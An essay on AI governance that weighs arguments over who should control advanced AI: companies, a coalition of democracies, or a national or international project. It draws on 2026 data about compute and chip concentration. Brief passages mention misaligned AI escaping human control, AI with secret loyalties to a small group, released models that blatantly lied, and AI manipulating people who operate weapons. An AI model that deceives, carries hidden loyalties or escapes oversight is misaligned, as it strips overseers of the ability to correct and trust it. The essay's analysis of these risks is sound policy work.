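# Who should control advanced AI, and whether that decides who benefits

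## The argument, and who controls advanced AI today

Who should control advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is disputed in AI governance, the study of how companies, governments and other institutions should manage the technology. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most intellectual work. Some writers call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), others powerful AI or superintelligence. A small number of companies, most of them American, build the frontier models, which are the most capable models at a given time. They train and run these models on specialised chips in data centres, together known as compute. As the technology gets much stronger, some people favour leaving it in the hands of a careful company, while others favour a government, a coalition of democracies, an international body or the widest possible public.

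One argument recurs on behalf of several of these candidates:

1. Advanced AI will give great power to whoever holds it.
2. Someone will build it soon, whatever any one group decides.
3. A rival who got it first would misuse it.
4. The favoured group would use it better.
5. The favoured group can get the lead and keep it.
6. Therefore the favoured group should hold advanced AI.

Different speakers favour different groups and name different rivals, but the argument follows the same steps each time, so "the favoured-group argument" is a fair name for it.

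Premise 1 rests mostly on the observation that large undertakings have always needed many people, who could refuse to take part. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives the examples of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs about 1.5 million. A group with a large AI workforce could act on that scale without having to persuade anyone. Premise 5 often depends on an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress in which AI does the research that improves AI, so that a developer slightly ahead gains a large lead. 80,000 Hours takes this seriously but notes that it might not happen, because the rapid progress might not last or commercial competition might keep strong models in many hands.

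Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that many leaders of the frontier companies think superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if bigger models trained on more compute keep improving at the present rate, while other researchers are more sceptical. The argument can still hold if superintelligence doesn't arrive that soon, because it relies on premise 2 only for the claim that one group's abstention would not stop the others.

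Premises 3 and 4 require the favoured group only to be better than its rival, not to be good, and this is a large part of the argument's appeal. It is also a weakness, because the rival can make the same argument with the names switched. If Washington and Beijing each believe that they can win and that the other would misuse advanced AI, both have a reason to race, but at most one of them can be right about premise 5.

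Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion depends on three more assumptions. The first is that the effort to reach advanced AI first does no more damage than the rival would have done. The second is that the holder can steer the AI at all, which is the problem of alignment (making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend). The third is that dividing control among several parties is no better than giving it to one. Defenders of the argument seldom state these assumptions, and much of the disagreement is about them.

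People who make this argument usually also claim that whoever controls advanced AI will decide how its benefits are distributed. Either claim could be true without the other. A careful group might be the right holder because AI helps people make weapons, while competition lowers prices and governments tax the profits, so that the gains spread without the group deciding anything. The favoured-group argument would then be right and the benefit claim wrong. If instead the holder does decide who gains, but no available group deserves that trust, the benefit claim is true and counts against handing AI to any one group. People who offer the benefit claim as a further reason for their own side to win are therefore relying on premise 4 a second time.

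### OpenAI's founding

An early and well-documented use of the argument comes from the founding of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, the leading AI laboratory of the time, the year before. In December 2015 Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others announced OpenAI as a non-profit. They wanted to compete with Google without taking its place, and said they would publish their research and spread AI as broadly and evenly as was safe.

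The promise came under strain within two years. By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed far more money for compute than a non-profit could raise, and they negotiated over creating a for-profit company. Musk wanted majority ownership and initial control. On 20 September 2017 Sutskever, writing for Brockman as well, told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an AGI dictatorship. Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, and argued that it was also a reason not to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. In the same email they told Altman that they did not understand why the chief executive title mattered so much to him. Musk broke off the talks, then left the board in early 2018. The emails became public in November 2024 through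 his lawsuit against OpenAI.

These people agreed about the rival and about their own good intentions, but they fell out over which of them would have control. Premise 4 is about a group, but particular people in it hold the votes, shares and passwords. The 2017 emails are unusually direct evidence that insiders saw the difference.

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 was partly an answer. The company committed itself to using any influence over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also held that it could have such influence only if it was at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, which is premise 5 in practice. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.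 Few favoured groups have written down a condition for giving up the lead, but OpenAI reserved the right to judge whether another project was value-aligned.

### Power, control and extreme concentration

"Power" and "control" are central terms in this debate, but people often use them loosely. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, a July 2026 essay by Stead and Hobbs, defines power as an actor's ability to "secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". They adapt this from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Under both definitions, power is a matter of degree and depends on who is resisting, so a company can have a lot of power over its customers but very little over an army.

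*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This does not require command over any particular object, and the paper illustrates the difference with a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so goes hungry. On this account, whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them later, sense what is happening and intervene, and keep subordinates and subsystems working towards the same ends. They must also have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The paper adds that control is relative to who has it and at what level. A firm might direct its models well while the citizens around it lose their say over their own lives. A firm can also own every chip and every model file and still fail to control advanced AI, if the system does not do what its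 owner wants. When AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct them, the failure is called loss of control.

Control over AI also has layers, held by different parties. The bottom layer is inputs, mainly chips and data centres. The middle layer is training, where the developer shapes a model's abilities and goals. The top layer is access, the power to decide who may use the model and for what.

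Anthropic trains the Claude models and writes the rules for their use, but it owns very little of the hardware. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, describes how Anthropic rents most of its compute from Amazon and Google and has also agreed to rent a whole data centre from xAI, now part of SpaceX, for up to $15 billion a year. Google and xAI both compete with Anthropic. Governments intervene at every layer. Export controls act on inputs and access by limiting which foreigners may buy chips and chip-making machines or get access to models. In the dispute of late 2025 and early 2026 over AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk even though, as Segal recounts, US forces were using Claude in operations in Iran.

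The importance of the access layer may become clear only when somebody changes the terms. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI altering the interface to its older GPT-3.5 model, which left hundreds of applications built on it facing costly migrations. A developer that releases an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. The developer permanently gives up control of the access layer for that model.

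Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power extreme if it meets three conditions. First, AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power. Second, they must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the disempowerment must become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Other writers call this entrenchment lock-in.

They list several routes to acquisition: exclusive access to the best models, exclusive access to hardware, or an advantage from combining AI with something else, such as a state's security services. In one of their examples, a developer makes its systems widely available but still captures almost all of the economic gain because of how the market works, so wide access does not guarantee wide benefit. They say disempowerment can be political, economic, military or a matter of what people are able to know. Entrenchment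 could happen because rulers no longer need generals, officials or workers who might desert them, or because a lead in AI keeps renewing itself.

The definition is usefully demanding. A company with a huge market share has made some progress towards the first condition but may be far from meeting the other two. For scale, 80,000 Hours notes that no company today earns as much as 1% of world GDP.

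### Who holds what in 2026

Several statistics about concentration in AI circulate widely, and some of them have drifted from what their original sources measured.

Nvidia accounted for 83% of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs. This figure is an estimate, because chip companies do not consistently disclose exact sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the most detailed public source, combines company earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports, and the high end of most of its ranges is about twice the low end. Nvidia's share of computing power is probably smaller than its share by value, because Epoch prices Nvidia's chips at what outside customers pay, but prices the chips Google designs for itself at what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom. By the end of 2025, Google's chips supplied almost 4 million of the roughly 20 million "H100-equivalents"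 sold worldwide (Epoch's unit, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip), or close to a fifth. Chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei reduce Nvidia's share further.

Nvidia designs chips but does not make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and Stead and Hobbs repeat the common figure that it makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. A 2021 study by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group found that Taiwan had 92% of the manufacturing capacity for the most advanced logic chips, those below 10 nanometres, in 2019. Bureau français de Taïwan (2025), France's office in Taipei, puts Taiwan's share of logic chips in that class at 69% for 2022 and gives a forecast of 47% for 2032. A stricter definition of "most advanced" would raise Taiwan's share, so 90% may well be right for the newest chips, but it is not reliable for advanced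 chips in general. The research firm TrendForce estimated that TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, including old designs, reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

Other components are about as scarce. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor.

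The ownership of compute is where the figures have become most tangled. Stead and Hobbs write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI compute. Epoch AI needs five companies to get there: those three plus Meta and Oracle owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch's estimate for Meta alone is about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of the world total. Take that away and four companies are left with about 60%, so the three must own less. (Control can run a little ahead of ownership, since Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller firms and lets it out again.)

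The two-thirds figure for three companies appears to describe cloud computing in general, which is how Brookings uses it, but it is slightly high even for that. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research figures for the third quarter of 2026, when Amazon took 26% of spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, for a total of 61% of a $168 billion market.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. OpenAI's founders set out to prevent Google's lead in AI, yet Google still owns more of this key input than anyone else. OpenAI may nevertheless use more compute than Google's own AI laboratory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents available to it, Google DeepMind about 1.6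 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, though the uncertainty is wide enough that DeepMind may have been ahead. Meta's laboratory and SpaceX's xAI came next.

Together these five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to smaller developers and to uses such as recommending posts and adverts and running open-weight models. Their share may not stay that low. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, if OpenAI and Anthropic hold 20% between them and grow a third faster than the world as a whole, they reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

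The imbalance between countries is larger. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, which excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. Segal's figures, which compare the performance of chip clusters by country, are 75% for the United States and 15% for China as of May 2025. The United States is far ahead in hardware on both measures. The hardware and models in the United States are overwhelmingly in private hands. Segal reports that private American investment in AI was more than $109 billion in 2024, while federal spending on non-defence AI research was roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year.

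Three developers receive nearly all of what businesses pay to build on AI models through programming interfaces. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on companies' AI spending from November, puts Anthropic's share at 55%, OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9%. Menlo invests in Anthropic, and the ranking of the top two is open to doubt. A survey of large companies by a16z, another venture capital firm, put OpenAI's share of their spending on models at about 56%. The a16z survey is older, but that doesn't explain the gap, because Menlo already had Anthropic well ahead in 2025.

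Payment records avoid some of the problems with surveys. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that 44.8% of the US businesses that use the payments company Ramp paid Anthropic in October 2026, and 40.6% paid OpenAI. SpaceX's AI business was third at 6.3%, up more than two percentage points in a month. These figures count each business equally, but 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers.

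Spending also understates how much people use the alternatives. Open-weight and other open-source models account for 4% of spending in Menlo Ventures' figures but 19% of usage, and Brookings cites MIT and Georgia Tech researchers who found almost the same split. About a fifth of usage is therefore already outside the access layer that the big developers control.

### Which premise each view rejects

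These figures support premise 5 of the favoured-group argument but weaken premise 2, the claim that someone will build advanced AI soon regardless. If a few firms supply nearly all the chips, a group that commands those firms has a better chance of getting ahead and staying there, but governments can also slow everyone down more easily.

People who want democracies to hold the lead accept the whole argument, with a coalition of states as the favoured group. Those who want one national project mostly accept it too, but they reject premise 4 when the group is a private company, because they think a firm that answers to investors shouldn't control something this powerful. Supporters of an international project doubt premise 5 when the group is any single country, and think today's rival could become a partner.

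Advocates of spreading AI widely reject premise 4. They argue that no group stays trustworthy once nobody can check it, and that many holders would restrain one another. The worry that a government or company might use AI to seize power at home also counts against premise 4. Opponents of racing dispute premise 2 and deny the unstated assumption that the winner could control what it had built. Others accept that somebody will be first but doubt that the lead would last, so they reject premise 5. People who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, question premise 1.

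Critics of the benefit claim expect who gains to depend more on competition, taxes and labour markets than on who owns the models. Some of them accept every premise of the favoured-group argument.

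## The case for a lead held by democracies

The most developed version of the favoured-group argument names a coalition of democracies as the group and the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as the main rival. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made this case in a series of essays since 2024. Other heads of AI companies have made similar arguments. Freethink's *How AI is being drafted for a digital cold war* recounts Sam Altman's argument that "democratic AI" had to stay ahead of "authoritarian AI". He had reasoned in much the same way in 2015, when he wanted someone other than Google to develop advanced AI first.

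### Two proposals from 2024

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about the good that AI could do. He expected AI to improve health and reduce poverty more or less by its nature, but saw no strong reason to think it would favour democracy or peace. AI can help both sides of a conflict, and better propaganda and surveillance are especially useful to autocrats. He concluded that democracies needed to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrived.

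Amodei called his plan the "entente strategy", after a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research group. The democracies would first gain a clear advantage, even a temporary one, by securing their supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying their adversaries' access to chips and chip-making machines. They would use AI to achieve military superiority (the stick) and offer its benefits (the carrot) to a growing circle of countries that supported their efforts to promote democracy. Eventually even the worst adversaries would be so isolated that they would be better off giving up the contest and accepting the same bargain. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a world in which the democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. Tegmark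 replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy was against America's own security interests.

Earlier that year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made a blunter case in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In one of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he used the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and at least matched the US-led coalition in numbers, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

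Aschenbrenner then supposed that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that speed, a one-year lead would equal at least ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would recreate the Gulf War gap. He thought it might even let the leader destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy could use them. The argument depends on the assumed speed and on turning research into weapons. The coalition in 1991 had already built its better tanks and missiles, but AI scientists would at first produce only designs, so the argument also requires robot factories that multiply quickly.

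His other reason for wanting a lead was safety. Developers might need to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that they could control what they were building. They could do this with a two-year lead, but with a two-month lead they would probably rush ahead. He thought an early treaty would be unstable, because any signatory could secretly start a crash programme and gain a decisive lead. He therefore wanted the United States to offer China a deal only once it was clearly winning. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for non-proliferation and safety rules.

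Aschenbrenner's *The Project*, a later chapter, adds a coalition with two tiers. In the inner tier, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO allies would pool their resources with the United States. His model is the secret Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to develop nuclear weapons together and not to use them against anyone else without mutual consent. In the outer tier, other countries, including non-democracies, would get the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that the coalition would not use it against them offensively. In exchange, they would not build their own. He also wants the US government to take charge of development, which many supporters of a democratic lead do not.

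Aschenbrenner presented much of this as a forecast. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that describing AI as a contest for national security helps bring that contest about. Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's predictions in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* in May 2026 and found that his forecast of a coalition had not come true.

### Why chips come first

Export controls are the main practical tool in Amodei's plan. Aschenbrenner also supported them, but *The Free World Must Prevail* treats stopping China from stealing the American laboratories' research and models as most urgent. He thought China might soon make good enough chips in large numbers, and he expected the largest data centres to depend less on chips than on how fast a country could build, especially its power supply. Amodei sees chips and the machines that make them as the greatest bottleneck. Researchers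 can move and ideas can leak, but only a few firms, nearly all in the United States and allied countries, can make frontier chips or the machines that produce them.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the performance of American models on a fairly small training budget, and many people concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* replied that companies put the savings from cheaper training into better models. If $10 million of training produces a model that solves 40% of a set of coding tasks, a technique that doubles efficiency gets the same result for $5 million. In practice, companies still spend $10 million or more and train a better model. Both sides can use the technique, so the side with more chips should still end up ahead.

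Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips. If China could get that many, the world would be "bipolar". He thought this could go badly even if the two sides' models were equally good, because China could direct more of its talent and capital to military uses and had a larger industrial base. If China couldn't get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, and the leaders might make their advantage last by using AI to build better AI. He didn't think smuggling would close the gap, since people can hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion.

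In a footnote to the same essay, Amodei wrote that the goal was to stop authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, and that everyone, including people in China, should benefit from AI in science and medicine. His case for a democratic lead therefore doesn't require democracies to keep those benefits to themselves.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and argued that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting quickly. More compute lets a developer run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and this process speeds up as AI does more of the research. To keep the advantage, Anthropic wanted governments to act against chip smuggling and to restrict both the sale and the servicing of chip-making machines. It also wanted to stop Chinese firms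 from using American chips in data centres abroad, which is legal because US export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Finally, it wanted to curb distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

In a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), even Amodei doubts that the controls can work for more than a few years, because China will eventually make its own chips. He values those years because he thinks the critical period for building powerful AI will probably fall within them, and because they would give democracies a buffer they could use to build it more carefully.

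The buffer a lead provides is probably the best part of the case, because it gives people who worry about safety a reason to want one. But pausing uses up the lead. A coalition that is 18 months ahead and pauses for six is then about 12 months ahead, assuming its rival continues at the same pace. The coalition would also have to decide to pause while generals and investors point out what it loses by waiting. Amadori, in *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, doubts that this would happen and expects a coalition seeking the lead to cut corners like everyone else.

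The US government has not followed the plan consistently. In January 2026, as President Trump eased the ban on chip exports to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, Amodei called the decision "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

### The coalition proposed in June 2026

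Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) expands the entente into a longer list of policies. He begins by rejecting the habit of treating new technologies as instruments of trade policy, in which a country tries to spread its own "technology stack" as widely as possible. That may be sensible for telecoms equipment, where the seller mainly wants sales and influence. But Amodei expects AI to become the dominant source of both military and economic power, so he compares it to nuclear weapons, where who has them matters far more than who made money from the sale.

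He asks the reader to imagine a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses. A government could put 10 million each on military strategy, making drones, weapons research and intelligence. He thinks that a country without powerful AI, or even one that is three years behind, could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War.

Amodei argued in January that nuclear weapons might not be enough to deter an attack that used powerful AI. The AI might find nuclear submarines, hack the satellites that detect launches, or manipulate the people who operate the weapons. A country could also fall to surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment at which a nuclear response made sense. He wasn't sure any of this would work, but thought the stakes were too high to rely on deterrence.

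The comparison with swordsmen depends on a three-year gap, which is longer than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for and much longer than the lead it estimated in May. The comparison also does little to explain how a lead in models becomes a lead in war. In *The Race to What?*, a response to a later Amodei essay, Bauschard (2026) accepts that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves, but he finds the danger from a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks why manufacturing, energy and logistics should stop mattering.

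If AI is nonetheless as important as Amodei thinks, a loose set of trade deals will not be enough. He gives the coalition six aims:

1. **Managing the supply chain.** Members share chips and chip-making machines freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. Allies adopt controls similar to America's, which Amodei wants Congress to tighten.
2. **Coordinating on risks.** Members use compatible tests for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, so that companies don't face a different regime in every country. Police and intelligence agencies work together against misuse.
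3. **Sharing benefits.** Trade and regulatory policy spreads AI's gains faster within the coalition, for example through common approval rules for new medicines. Members also coordinate to bring benefits to developing countries.
4. **Mutual defence.** Members help to defend one another, and make sure that they have enough cyberdefences, drones and classified compute between them.
5. **Rejecting AI-powered repression.** Every member has to adopt safeguards against using AI to tyrannise its own people.
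6. **Macroeconomic cooperation.** Unemployment crises can spread across borders, so members coordinate their economic support for people whose jobs AI disrupts.

Members of the coalition would gain large benefits, and countries outside it would be at a clear disadvantage. It would start with democracies that already agree on most things and gradually admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei would like the whole world to join eventually. He thinks that if some regimes refused, the coalition would at least be in the best position to contain and outcompete them.

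A middling country might join the coalition for the chips, medicines and protection, but it has less to lose by staying out if it can buy adequate AI elsewhere. In the worse of the two futures in Anthropic's May paper, Huawei and Alibaba sell such AI cheaply across much of the developing world. The paper therefore recommends that Washington promote exports of American AI, though a few weeks later Amodei dismissed "diffusing" the technology stack. The two positions are compatible if the exports go to countries that accept the coalition's terms, but the May paper doesn't make rejecting AI-powered repression a condition for buyers.

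China's government would also be less likely to accept Amodei's offer than Aschenbrenner's. Aschenbrenner would promise not to interfere in China's affairs, so the CCP could sign and stay in power much as before. Amodei's fifth aim would require the CCP to give up the high-tech surveillance it already uses against Chinese citizens, so his terms are better for people in China.

In January 2026 Amodei called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. By December he favoured slowing it worldwide. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) lists national regulation, limits on distillation and chip export controls among his suggested methods. He wanted the United States to pause only if China did too, and thought this was worth trying for even though he rated the chances as "very low",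 according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). Export controls remain in his plan, now partly to slow everyone down, and he still holds that one side's restraint would not stop the other.

### Permanent repression and safer holders

Amodei and Aschenbrenner make premise 3, the danger from the rival, much stronger by arguing that AI could make repression permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and informers, who sometimes refuse orders or change sides. AI could replace them with machines that obey. It could also read everyone's messages and find disloyal groups before they grow. Aschenbrenner concludes that a ruler with a robotic army would no longer have to fear a coup or a popular uprising.

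This is a good reason to expect dictatorships to last longer, but it doesn't show that they would be permanent. Rulers would still quarrel and die, and they would have to keep control of the AI. I don't think the case requires permanence, though, since a tyranny that lasted for centuries would be bad enough.

A bigger difficulty is that a democratic lead wouldn't necessarily prevent repression inside China. A government can spy on its own citizens with AI that is well behind the frontier. Amodei concedes that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome there, and that several blocs could each repress their own people even if none could conquer the others. The lead protects people outside China from conquest far more directly than it protects people inside China from repression. To help them, the coalition would have to intervene in other countries. Amodei has suggested providing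 AI services that dictators cannot block and using intelligence agencies to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Any government that expected this would have a strong reason to stop the coalition from getting ahead.

In support of premise 4, that democracies would be safer holders, Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and so wants a system that can experiment and correct its mistakes. He also trusts constitutional government because its checks, such as generals refusing illegal orders, have survived for hundreds of years. But AI could remove this kind of check, as easily in Washington as in Beijing. Democracies would still have the advantage of starting with elections, courts and a free press, but their long record comes from a time when governments needed people to carry out their orders.

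### Amodei's limits on democratic governments

Amodei largely accepts this objection. His ranking of the actors most likely to misuse AI to seize power puts the CCP first, democracies with strong AI second, undemocratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies fourth. He compares democracies to an immune system, which people need but which can turn on the body. He thinks democracies should use AI for national defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic enemies, and he treats domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as red lines. He finds fully autonomous weapons harder to rule out, since Ukraine or Taiwan might need them. His main worry about them is that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

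The June essay proposes four legal changes. Courts, legislatures and senior human commanders would have authority over autonomous weapons, perhaps through an off switch held by judges or a legal review panel. Governments could not use fully autonomous weapons at home. Congress would close the loophole that lets agencies buy Americans' data from private companies and analyse it in bulk. Anyone facing regulatory or legal action would have a right to AI at least as capable as any the government was using against them.

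These would be useful laws, and the last is a clever way to stop AI from giving the state an advantage in every dispute. But they leave large gaps. The right to equal AI applies when the government takes action against someone, so it doesn't help people who don't know they are being watched. In January Amodei warned that the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution, and use AI to work out who was loyal. Closing the data-broker loophole wouldn't stop that, because the government would make the recordings itself. None of the four changes deals with mass propaganda, his other red line.

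Enforcement is a harder problem, because a judge's off switch works only if the people running the weapons have connected it. Amodei's alternative is to train the weapons to recognise legitimate authority, which assumes that alignment works and that someone trustworthy decides what counts as legitimate. A legislature can also repeal any of these laws, most easily when one party controls the whole government.

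The coalition is a weak check on its own members. They must have safeguards, but Amodei names no body to inspect those safeguards and no procedure for suspending a member that breaks the rules. Each state also keeps full authority over its own affairs. Small members might comply for fear of losing their chips, but it is much less clear what the others could do if the United States broke the rules, since it has most of the compute and the leading developers.

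Amodei also has a stake in the policy. Controls on chips and distillation hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and a coalition that buys trusted AI for its economies and armed forces would be a valuable customer. But some of his proposals would not help Anthropic, such as outside testing of frontier models, government power to block their release and possibly higher taxes on AI firms. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons also ended with the company being designated a supply-chain risk. This is some evidence that he is sincere about limits, but weaker evidence that he is sincere about chips and distillation, where the policy he favors helps his company. Aschenbrenner has a stake too. After leaving OpenAI, he founded an AI-focused investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to a course page from Aalborg University.

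## The case for one national or international project

Amodei's coalition would let private companies build advanced AI while governments set the terms of trade and defence. Others want a public authority to run the development itself, as Aschenbrenner expected Washington to do. Even Sam Altman has said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, though Futurism quotes him as adding that nationalisation "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory".

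Supporters of merging the leading efforts under public control hope that companies would stop cutting corners to beat one another. They also expect a single project to better protect model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to run a model elsewhere. And voters would get some say, through their representatives, in decisions a few executives make today. Having only one project would reduce racing, while public control would provide accountability, so a government could have either without the other.

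### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025) is a research note by Davidson and Hadshar. Forethought is a group that studies how the world should handle the arrival of advanced AI. They use "centralising" to mean merging all the Western projects, or closing all but the leader, so that one organisation does all the pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data). Several labs working under strict licensing rules would not count as centralised. Davidson and Hadshar treat "Western" as more or less American.

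A single Western project would have no Western competitor to race against. But its own teams might still compete, and regulation could restrain companies without merging them. Companies also have reasons to compete on safety. They can look for faults in one another's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

One reader of the note doubted this because they had seen no sign of a race to the top on safety in the previous year. In 2025 the same reader added that companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that people had kept using them. One author agreed that this was evidence against relying on customers, and had also become more worried about racing. The author still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were better than six. Five large American developers now use much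 of the world's AI compute, so on that view one or two mergers might help.

**Racing with China.** Pooling all Western compute would lengthen the American lead if nothing else changed, which should make the race less frantic. But Davidson and Hadshar think China might respond by merging its own projects, possibly faster than the US could. They also think a single American project would probably be more bureaucratic and produce fewer new ideas. China might blockade Taiwan to slow the American project down, or try harder to steal its models.

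They also suspect that a government that had merged its AI industry to beat China would find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment. This is a serious problem for anyone who, like Aschenbrenner, wants a lead so that developers can pause for safety.

**Information security.** One organisation has fewer systems to defend than several, and it could call on the government's best security experts. But it would also be a more attractive target, and some weaknesses grow with the number of staff and buildings. For example, a central project with 1,000 employees might replace three companies with 100 each.

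A reader argued for centralising with a made-up example in which a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the central project's model. With three companies to target, the thief has to divide the effort, so the chance falls to 33% for each, but the chance of stealing from at least one is still about 70%. This assumes that the three defences fail independently and that any company's model is as good to steal as the central project's. Davidson and Hadshar replied that security only has to be good enough, and guessed that the US government could protect between two and five projects very strongly. They expect centralising to do more to keep models away from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have more reason to try if there were one central project.

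Davidson and Hadshar's case against centralising rests mostly on the risk of concentrating power. They argue that a single project would have more resources than any company has now, and no Western rival with the expertise to expose its abuses. Outside expertise is especially important for exposing secret loyalties, which are hidden biases in an AI system towards its developers or some other small group. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best models early and cheaply, whereas a monopoly could keep the best ones for itself. The project would also be closer to the government than several companies could be, if only because there is just one president to work with.

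Careful design could reduce these dangers. The government might let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, open the project to outside scrutiny, and ban it from political lobbying or investing in the media. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such rules would hold, because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A monopoly has no competitors to lose customers to, so it could break the rules without penalty unless someone could enforce them.

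Their best guess is that centralising would probably do more harm than good, but they are much more confident that nobody knows. Centralising could make the United States more likely to beat China and also more likely to become a dictatorship, and they don't know how to weigh these effects against each other. They also think how well either arrangement is done matters more than the number of projects. A well-run monopoly with real checks might be better than several badly regulated companies, though a government able to run such a monopoly could probably have regulated the companies well too.

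Whether a single project is better also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates. One reader compared each project to a draw from an urn of safe and dangerous systems, and argued that a single dangerous draw could be fatal because humanity is easier to attack than to defend. If each draw carries a 5% risk of disaster, six projects together carry a risk of about 26%.

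The calculation treats the draws as independent, though labs use similar methods and would probably make similar mistakes. It also counts projects when it should probably count models, since one project that trained six generations of models would draw six times. One author answered that one good lab could save the rest by finding a reliable way to align AI or proving that the usual methods fail, and that having more labs makes this more likely. But the author conceded that more labs could easily do more harm than good once AI could design world-ending weapons. If so, the best number of projects may fall as the technology improves.

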